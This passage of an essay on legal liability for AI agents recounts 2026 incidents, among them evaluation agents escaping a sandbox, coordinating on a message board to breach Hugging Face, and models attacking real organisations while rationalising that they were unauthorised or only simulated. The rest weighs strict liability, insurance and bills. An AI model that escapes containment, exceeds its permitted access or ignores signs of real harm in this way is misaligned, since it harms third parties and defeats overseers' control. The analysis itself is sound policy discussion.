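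A developer can be to blame for what an agent does without having foreseen the exact act. A zookeeper who leaves the lion's cage open cannot predict whom the lion will bite, but he is still to blame because he could foresee that it might bite someone. It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm that must be foreseeable. "Something could go wrong" is true of every project, but almost nothing is foreseeable if the description has to include the date and the victim. A reasonable test is whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Agents that get stuck on a test may leave it to look for the answers" is specific enough, because it suggests checking for ways out and watching the agents.

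By this test, unpredictability is a poor excuse. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who calls advanced models "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable". If he is right, developers can know in advance that they cannot predict what a model will do, which is a reason to contain it more carefully or not to run it.

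Responsibility can also come with a role. A dam operator has to watch the water, warn the town downstream and help repair the damage after a storm, even though she is not to blame for the storm. A company that runs powerful agents arguably takes on similar duties, whether or not it could have foreseen a particular breach. This fills less of the gap than the other replies, because the company is to blame only if it neglects those duties. Making it pay even when it has done nothing wrong would require strict liability.

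### How OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity against Hugging Face came from a research model that the company never meant to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

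For the test, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It also left out the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its customers' agents. A test of hacking skill has to let models hack, but that doesn't justify skipping monitoring, since a monitor that only watches won't lower a model's score. OpenAI did not run its monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had improved its monitoring with hindsight by then, so the estimate may be generous.

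The only remaining safeguard was containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. The sandbox could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service was connected to the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the service contained flaws that nobody knew about.

The tasks also pushed agents to look for a way out. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up. They used the package service as a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

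People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this before it reached anyone else.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not make the significance clear to the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Responders traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents misusing the package service | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
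| 5–7 July | The service had crashed, and there were signs that an intruder had administrator control of it | Took it offline, blocked the known routes, told its maker, JFrog, and restarted the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by unidentified AI agents | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
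| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones taken from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

Restarting the tests on 7 July is the hardest decision in the table to excuse. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July and had begun to compromise Hugging Face's production systems by 11 July. They got out through a different flaw from the ones OpenAI had just blocked, so the particular act was hard to foresee. But staff knew what kind of harm to expect, because they had already traced misuse of the service to agents taking the same test. They could have waited or turned on the monitoring.

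The problem of many hands explains part of what happened. One team saw a message board in May and the on-call responders saw one in June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not understand what it meant. It would be harsh to put most of the blame on whoever was on call, because the company had decided how warnings were passed on and who could stop a test. Under its new rules, people who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

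Hugging Face noticed the attack first. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and removed intruding AI agents and reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it had to use an openly available one. OpenAI learned of the attack from this announcement and took another four days to work out that its own agents were involved.

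Almost everything known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents behaved, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sighting in May, the advice on 27 June and the days Hugging Face spent looking for its attacker.

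### How Claude entered other organisations' systems

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic started reviewing records on 23 July and stopped its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. On 27 July it notified the organisations and Irregular, the partner whose test environment the incidents had happened in. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

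Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the internet was available, so Claude did not have to break out of a sandbox. Neither company had checked this carefully enough, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic also ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses for released models. In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real company, and Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

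Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though another company had helped cause the problem. This puts the idea of a role with duties into practice, and it settles who has to make repairs without first settling who was most at fault.

At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it found was part of the exercise. In a later, longer assessment, which added a fourth incident from January, Anthropic concluded instead that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. Researchers reran parts of the malicious software incident, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, and changed what the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had no meaningful effect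 on the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

This shifts fault from the test setup towards the model, but not away from Anthropic, which trained the model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long. To see what such tasks can do, it also trained a model on 80 tasks at which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model was inclined to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, did not misbehave as much.

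That is good support for tracing blame back to earlier choices, because it shows that decisions about training tasks can affect how likely an agent is to break into things months later. It does not show that flawed tasks caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspects they contributed but could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had entered a government system before the attack on Hugging Face. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task in June when it reached public and non-public data on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the access happened on 18 June. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, twelve weeks later, on 10 September,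 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

The direct harm seems to have been small. Albanese said that "at this stage" nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Albanese was angry about the wait, which he thought was "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

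Even if nobody could have foreseen that an agent would enter the portal, people at OpenAI were responsible for watching their agents and for deciding when to tell the portal's owner, so a responsibility gap could not explain the wait. The two dates do not show how much of the twelve weeks passed before OpenAI discovered the access. If it found out only in September, its main failure was in monitoring. If it knew much earlier, it was slow to warn the people affected. By contrast, it told Hugging Face the same day it traced the attack to its agents.

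### Rogue AI or human hubris

Much of the coverage described an AI that had gone rogue, and there is some truth in that. In extracts OpenAI published from the agents' written reasoning, one agent noted that attacking an unrelated company was "arguably unauthorized" but continued towards its goal. Another had doubts and paused, then resumed when a fellow agent gave it the go-ahead. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But other agents who saw the message board refused to take part, so the situation did not make the attack inevitable.

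The rival reading is that the people in charge were overconfident. According to PentesterLab (2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery had repeatedly seen agents find unintended paths in its own tests, and it thought the behaviour was predictable and that OpenAI should have contained it. Anthropic had already reported that one of its Mythos models had escaped from a sandbox and emailed a researcher. On 20 July, OpenAI described pausing a model that had escaped from a sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI did not say when this had happened, so the incident is weaker evidence of what the company knew before the attack. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now so capable in so many ways that people can lose track of any one of them (quoted in Forlini, *Hugging Face drops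 in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

Some well-informed people were still surprised. One of the outside investigators called the attack "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. These reactions are compatible if they concern different things. It was foreseeable that an agent might leave a test to look for answers, and ProjectDiscovery had watched similar things happen. It was much harder to expect that agents working on separate tasks would find each other, divide up the work and attack another company together. A developer can be to blame for failing to guard against an agent leaving a test, even if the joint attack surprised it.

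The companies made ordinary mistakes. OpenAI restarted a test without knowing enough about why it had gone wrong, and Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. "Hubris" is not quite the right word, because the companies were running these tests to find out how dangerous their models were, as a cautious developer should. "Rogue" is also misleading if it suggests that the agents had plans of their own from the start. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned tasks.

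Developers also can't count on the agent to stop itself. In the most encouraging of Anthropic's incidents, a research model ended its attack once it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic reran the incident from various points, the model usually kept attacking.

### Whether someone else would have built it anyway

A developer cannot excuse building such models by saying that a competitor would build them instead. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable hacking abilities soon. Even if it is right, each developer is responsible for what it builds, just as a hired killer is responsible for a murder even if his client could have hired someone else and the victim might have died anyway.

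The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Someone who judges acts only by their results would probably tell George to take it. Williams thought this missed something, because it matters to George that he would be the one doing the work. But even a person who cares only about results has to assume that George will do less harm than the enthusiast, and George loses that reason for taking the job if he is just as zealous.

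Anthropic's argument that careful developers should be at the frontier is only as good as the care Anthropic takes. A company that justifies building a dangerous model by saying it will be more careful than its rivals has set itself a higher standard than theirs. Leaving a test connected to the internet for months counts against Anthropic, but searching for the mistake and publishing it counts in its favour.

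The excuse also works only if the competitor would have caused the same harm at about the same time. If the competitor's model had come a year later, Hugging Face would have had another year to strengthen its defences. Even then, the excuse covers at most the decision to build. A competitor might well have trained a similar model in 2026, but it would not have restarted OpenAI's test on 7 July or left Services Australia uninformed until September.

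## The case for making developers pay

Damage caused by an agent has a cost even when nobody is to blame, and the victim bears it unless the law makes someone else pay. Hugging Face had to find and remove another company's agents before it knew whose they were. Under strict liability, it could recover the cost of that work by showing that OpenAI's agents had caused the damage, without proving that anyone had been careless.

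### Why the developer

The law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities. People who keep a tiger have to pay if it bites a neighbour, however carefully they built the cage. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that companies developing the most advanced AI should be strictly liable too. American courts generally apply strict liability to an activity if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, thinks that training the most advanced models meets both conditions, since few companies do it and nobody knows how to make the models reliably safe. He concedes that courts may hesitate to treat any kind of software the way they treat dynamite, which is a good reason for legislatures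 to decide the question.

Developers have the most control over the risk. They decide what to train an agent to do, which safeguards to include and when to release it. A deployer can't retrain the model. It may later remove an approval step, but a developer that had to pay for the consequences could refuse to allow that, or charge more for an agent without the step.

Developers also know far more about their systems than the people harmed by them do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, stresses this in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Most evidence of carelessness is inside the developer's own laboratories, where victims can't see it. The public knows that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July because OpenAI published this. A company that expected a negligence suit would have a reason to publish less.

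Even a victim who had every document might be unable to prove negligence. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorised purchases. To prove negligence, the journalist would have to show that OpenAI should have built better safeguards, and perhaps nobody knew how. Weil makes the same argument about much larger harms. A court will rarely find a developer careless for leaving out a precaution that nobody had yet invented. Under strict liability the developer pays anyway, so it has a reason to invent one.

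Unlike the journalist, who chose to use Operator, Services Australia had no chance to refuse to take part in OpenAI's health research or to ask for a better contract. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that doesn't pay for the harm it does to outsiders tends to take too many risks, because it weighs all its profit against only part of the damage.

The case for making developers pay doesn't depend on where agency comes from. Under strict liability, a developer would pay the same for harm caused by an agent it had trained to be persistent as for harm caused by one that had become persistent by accident, so courts could leave the origin of agency to researchers. The Future of Life Institute does take a side, attributing every catastrophic harm from an AI model to the people who designed, trained and released it.

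### An approval step worth $50 million

A hypothetical example shows how strict liability is meant to change a developer's decision, and when it fails to. A developer can sell an agent that asks for approval before important actions, or one that is fully autonomous. The fully autonomous agent earns the developer $50 million more, because customers dislike interruptions. The chance that the agent does $1 billion of harm to other people is 2% if it asks for approval and 10% if it is fully autonomous.

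| Expected cost | With approval step | Fully autonomous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to other people | $20 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| What the developer pays if victims can collect everything | $20 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| What the developer pays if victims can collect at most $400 million | $8 million | $40 million | $32 million |

With no liability, the developer chooses full autonomy and makes an extra $50 million, while other people bear an extra $80 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer bears the $80 million itself, so it keeps the approval step. A negligence rule could have the same effect, but only if the developer expected that victims could prove that leaving out the step was careless. Strict liability also makes the developer pay for the 2% risk that remains with the approval step. The developer therefore has a reason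 to look for further precautions, and not to sell the agent at all if the whole product would earn less than $20 million.

Now suppose the developer has only $400 million that a court can reach. If the disaster happens, it goes bankrupt and its victims cannot recover the other $600 million. Full autonomy adds $32 million (8% of $400 million) to its expected costs, less than the $50 million it gains, so it goes ahead. Lawyers call a defendant like this judgment-proof. Strict liability deters this developer only if victims can collect more than $625 million, because 8% of $625 million is $50 million.

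Compulsory insurance is one way to close the gap. If the law requires $1 billion of cover, an insurer whose premium equals the expected cost of claims will charge $20 million with the approval step and $100 million without it. The developer then faces the full $80 million difference before release, and victims can collect from the insurer. Weil wants a state agency to set the minimum cover, with higher minimums for more dangerous systems. He also values insurers as a second opinion, because a reckless developer would have to persuade a more cautious company to insure a dangerous system before deploying it.

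This works only if insurers can tell the two versions apart. If an insurer charges $60 million for either, the developer pays nothing extra for full autonomy and will choose it again. The insurer would also have to make the approval step a condition of the cheaper policy, or the developer could buy the policy and then remove the step. Both tasks require information about the agent that developers rarely publish. The Institute for Law & AI adds that insurance depends on liability. If companies don't expect to lose in court, even a compulsory policy will be cheap and its price won't reflect the risk.

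### Damages for near misses

Some disasters are too large for any insurer to cover. Weil wrote in Noema that an AI system might kill a million people, and that no company could pay for that. If a judgment would already bankrupt a company, the threat of a larger one gives it no further reason to be careful. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that courts charge companies for the risk of a disaster before it happens, through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensating the victim.

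The occasion would be a near miss, in which an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. A simple version of the calculation is:

D = U × p / q

D is the punitive award for each near miss, U is the part of the disaster's cost that victims could never collect, p is the chance of the disaster, and q is the chance of a near miss. In the example, U is $600 million. If near misses are three times as likely as the disaster, the award is $200 million, which the developer can pay. Full autonomy raises the chance of a near miss from 6% to 30%, so the awards add $48 million to the developer's expected cost. The disaster itself adds $32 million, for a total of $80 million, so the developer keeps the approval step.

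In practice, nobody knows p or q. A court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and each side's experts would give very different figures. Weil could answer that developers usually pay nothing now, and that even a rough charge would be closer to the right amount.

A developer might also respond to these awards by preventing the near misses without reducing the larger risk. For example, it could train its agents never to make small unauthorised purchases without making them any less likely to attack a bank. Weil acknowledges this danger in comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal. He would make the award depend heavily on whether the best way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the chance of the large one. The developer of a faulty shopping agent would then face little or no punitive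 award, because fixing the fault would not make an attack on a bank less likely.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face looks like a good case for a large award under this test. Better containment and monitoring would have protected Hugging Face, and would also reduce the chance that a more capable model escapes from a test and does much more harm. Current American law gives courts little room to make such an award. Weil lists the narrow limits on punitive damages as one of the law's two main shortcomings, along with the need to prove negligence. He was still proposing strict liability, compulsory insurance and the new punitive damages together in a February 2026 talk, according to Harvard College (2026).

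### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states to adopt. It declares the development and release of frontier AI to be abnormally dangerous, which would spare courts the decision Weil expects them to avoid. Developers would be strictly liable, but only for harm on a very large scale:

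- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property within 12 months

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over a year across all of a developer's models. The bill covers companies that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and that control a model able to do such harm. The model must be capable in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, so a system built for one narrow task is exempt. The model does not have to be autonomous, so a company could not avoid liability by selling tools instead of agents. If a chatbot gave someone decisive help with a biological weapon, its developer would be liable just as if an agent had done the damage alone.

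Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model "acted autonomously, acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design", or that it had intelligence or intent. The bill also denies AI models legal personhood, so nobody could sue a model instead of its developer.

If several developers have worked on a model in turn, the bill makes them jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the full damages from any one of them. Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, a second trains it further, and the resulting model does $2 billion of damage. If the second company is bankrupt, the first has to pay all $2 billion, even if a court thinks it contributed only a quarter of the harm. It can claim the rest from the second company, but it may recover little. This is hard on the first company, but it protects victims and gives developers a reason to care who builds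 on their models.

The bill exempts deployers, users, universities and makers of scaffolds that the developer does not control. It also cancels any contract that would make them reimburse the developer, because the institute objects that developers use such contracts to pass liability to small firms that can't test or repair the model. But this goes too far when a deployer caused the harm. If a bank removes every approval step against the developer's advice, the bill makes the developer pay for any resulting harm and prevents it from recovering the money through an indemnity clause. Victims could still sue the bank for negligence, because the bill leaves other law in place, and the developer could refuse to supply such customers.

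The high thresholds are a more serious weakness. They make the bill easier to defend politically, but they leave out almost everything agents have done so far. None of the 2026 incidents at Hugging Face, Services Australia or in Anthropic's tests came close to 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Even the invented example falls just short, because the damage has to *exceed* $1 billion. The bill therefore applies strict liability only to the largest disasters, where a developer is most likely to run out of money, yet it doesn't require insurance. It also provides no damages for near misses.

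### California and the European Union

California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. Unlike the model bill, it has no damage threshold and covers deployers and users as well as developers. But it does not introduce strict liability. A victim suing for negligence still has to prove it, and defendants may still offer evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

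The European Union has gone further for some harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury, but need not show that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

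This answers much of the complaint that victims can't see inside the laboratory, but the directive has large gaps for agents. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to their private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so an owner whose agent bought the wrong tickets for a trade fair could not claim. Hugging Face could not have claimed either, because only individuals can, and because most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. Manufacturers can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could be a generous defence when systems surprise their own developers.

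The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

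On 22 October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, divided over whether to bring such rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. She wants the act to cover testing and development as well as finished products, which would close the gap that affected Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook.

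*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, agrees with Kokalari that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and fine them. These powers could make developers more careful, but fines do not go to the people developers have harmed, so the Act does not replace a liability law. Reviving the 2022 proposal for such a law would not make developers strictly liable, because it was about proving fault.

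### Bills before the US Congress

The Trump administration also prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that go rogue, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflicts over who pays. Relying on lawsuits makes sense only if victims can win them, but the federal policy framework that The Fulcrum described earlier in the year opposed open-ended liability and called for protecting developers when a third party misuses their tools. As late as 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still identified essential gaps in the law, above all for the developers of models.

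Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. None has become law, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Stage reached | Main rule for developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 and sent to committee | Victims can sue over AI systems as they can over other products |
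| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Outsiders harmed by an agent can sue its developer more easily |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, late 2026 | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders |

The AI LEAD Act, from the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, is the most fully worked out of these proposals. Haykel explains that American courts have usually treated software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability. The bill would classify AI systems as products. It would give victims four kinds of claim, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025): negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise, and strict liability for a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The strict liability claim still requires a defect, so a developer whose agent did enormous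 damage without being defective would owe nothing under that claim, but would have to pay under the model bill.

A deployer counts as a developer under the AI LEAD Act if it substantially modifies a system or deliberately misuses it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary. The court must dismiss any other deployer from the case unless the developer is bankrupt or is abroad and out of the court's reach. In those cases, the victim can collect from the deployer, which may then try to recover the money from the developer. This helps a victim who could otherwise collect only $400 million of a $1 billion loss, and it gives deployers a reason not to buy agents from companies that couldn't pay damages. But a small deployer may have to pay for harm caused by a design it never saw. The bill also invalidates contract terms that waive a victim's rights or unreasonably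 limit liability, and it allows states to pass stronger laws.

The other proposals focus on agents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties harmed by agents to sue the developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. These third parties have the best claim on a developer because they never agreed to any terms of service.

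The draft SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, has a similar aim. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes its liability clause as ambitious because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The clause seems meant to cover acts like the attack on Hugging Face. Much would depend on whose intentions count. If a deployer tells an agent to get a competitor's prices and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers, the deployer may have intended the result but not the method. The draft also provides for government testing of models, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

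Hawley has also joined Democratic senator Chris Murphy in a bill on hacking by agents. Under the bill, both developers and operators could face criminal and civil liability, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. After his company's agents attacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

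### Innovation, open weights and losses nobody can pay

The most common objection to strict liability is that it would slow innovation. Weil replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Building an AI system should still be profitable if it does more good than harm, and the public is better off without systems that don't.

This reply is too simple, because a developer pays for all of the harm but rarely collects all of the benefit. Suppose full autonomy earns the developer $50 million and saves its customers time worth another $60 million. The total benefit of $110 million is greater than the $80 million of added harm, yet the developer would still lose $30 million. It could recover that loss by raising prices, since its customers would still gain after paying $30 million more. The objection is therefore weak for a product whose users can pay for what they get, but stronger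 for research that benefits everyone, including people who never pay the developer.

This problem is most serious for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. The developer may earn nothing from most users, and it can't watch what they do, send them a fix or take the model back. Under the model bill, it would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or its descendants caused. A company that expected this liability would probably keep its best models to itself, and small firms and university researchers would lose access to them. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published by From the New World, argues that the law should separate the liability of users from that of researchers, because people can assess risks more rationally in a specific application, such as a blender, than in general research.

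Weil accepts that stricter rules may substantially inhibit open development and thinks the danger can justify this. He argues that a company should restrict who can use its model unless it can be confident the model can't do enormous damage in the wrong hands. He also finds it odd to spend public money on competing with China and then give Chinese companies the results. His case is good for models with dangerous abilities but weak for others, so the outcome depends on which models a law covers. The model bill sets a fairly high threshold, covering catastrophes and very large training runs. But it also requires the harm to be "reasonably foreseeable," which brings back some of the argument about foresight that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

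The blender comparison works less well for general agents. Regulators can test a blender for the use its maker intended, but nobody can list all of a general agent's uses in advance and test each one.

The last objection is that some losses would be too large for anyone to pay. A no-fault compensation fund, one of the alternatives Haykel discusses, would get money to victims sooner. But it would deter developers only if those that took greater risks had to contribute more, and a large enough disaster would exhaust it. Compulsory insurance has the same limit, and Weil proposes the damages for near misses to address losses too large for insurance to cover.

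Weil concedes that punitive damages would deter only the kinds of disasters that smaller, more likely incidents foreshadow. If an AI system behaved perfectly until it could do something irreversible, there would be no near misses for a court to punish, and the worst outcomes might leave no court to hear a case. He has written that it isn't clear to him whether any politically viable policy would do much about such risks.

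In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He prefers liability because it makes developers bear the cost of their risks directly, without requiring officials to know in advance which precautions will work. This is a strong argument for agents that give some warning, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, but if a system gives none, a government would have to intervene before there is any harm to sue over.

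## The case for holding deployers, users and the careless liable

A rule that always holds the developer liable takes no account of what anyone else did. In August 2026 the Australian press reported that Andrew, who works for an AI company, had asked an agent to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, running Anthropic's Claude. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent allegedly exploited a flaw in the booking software to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do. Anthropic had trained the model, but Andrew had chosen the agent and set it the task, and somebody else had written the faulty booking software.

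People who oppose strict liability for developers disagree about who should pay when an agent causes harm. Some say that whoever sets an agent to work should answer for what it does. Others say that developers, like everyone else, should pay only for harm they cause by being careless. The two rules differ most clearly for a deployer who took every reasonable precaution, since she would pay under the first but not the second.

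### Whoever sets the agent to work

In agency law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. A contract the agent makes binds the principal if she authorised it, if she led the other side to believe she had, or if she found out later and accepted it. Suppose the owner preparing for a trade fair tells her AI agent to spend at most $500 on banners, and it orders $2,000 worth. She did not authorise the order. But she would still have to pay if she had told the printer that the agent does her firm's buying, since the printer could reasonably rely on that, or if she kept the banners. A court could reach these results without deciding whether software can legally be an agent, because they depend on what the owner did.

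Harm to outsiders falls under a different rule. Employers have to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully they chose and supervised them. An employer pays if its driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, but probably not if she had borrowed the van for a weekend away. The usual reasons for this rule carry over fairly well to AI agents. Like an employer, someone who uses an agent profits from the work and decides how much of it to have done.

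The comparison with employers is weaker on control. Employers are liable partly because they control how their employees work, whereas someone who hires an independent contractor usually doesn't have to pay for the contractor's carelessness. A homeowner tells the plumber which tap is leaking, not how to solder a pipe. Most users of commercial agents are like the homeowner, since they set a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. A deployer that writes the agent's instructions, picks its tools and decides when it must ask for approval is much more like an employer, so the argument from control is stronger against deployers than against ordinary users. Andrew was arguably both deployer and user, because he used an open-source scaffold rather than a finished product. If a human assistant had bumped someone from a waitlist to get him into a class, a court would probably decide that she was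 doing her job, though badly, and that he had to pay.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, defended a version of this position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson also criticised language that treats agents like people, because he thinks companies use it to avoid liability for outcomes they caused. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, reports Ferguson's claim that audit trails from supposedly uncontrollable systems had shown them following someone's instructions. A few days after the event, news outlets reported that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

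Ferguson's principle can also protect developers. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and the FTC later cancelled the order under his leadership. In his view, customers who ask for fake reviews are responsible for them. In the July breaches, OpenAI had set the task itself, so it could not blame a customer.

But judging liability by instruction can give a different answer from judging it by control. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face, and Andrew didn't ask for anyone to lose a place. If liability depends on the instruction, OpenAI and Andrew can both reply that the tool did something they didn't ask for. That reply fails if liability depends on control, because each of them decided what the agent could reach and how closely to watch it. Hennis's own example is about control. A sales team lets an agent merge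 duplicate customer records, and it merges two that belong to different people. Hennis holds the developer responsible for any fault in the merging itself, and the team responsible for giving the agent write access without a review step.

### Air Canada and Workday

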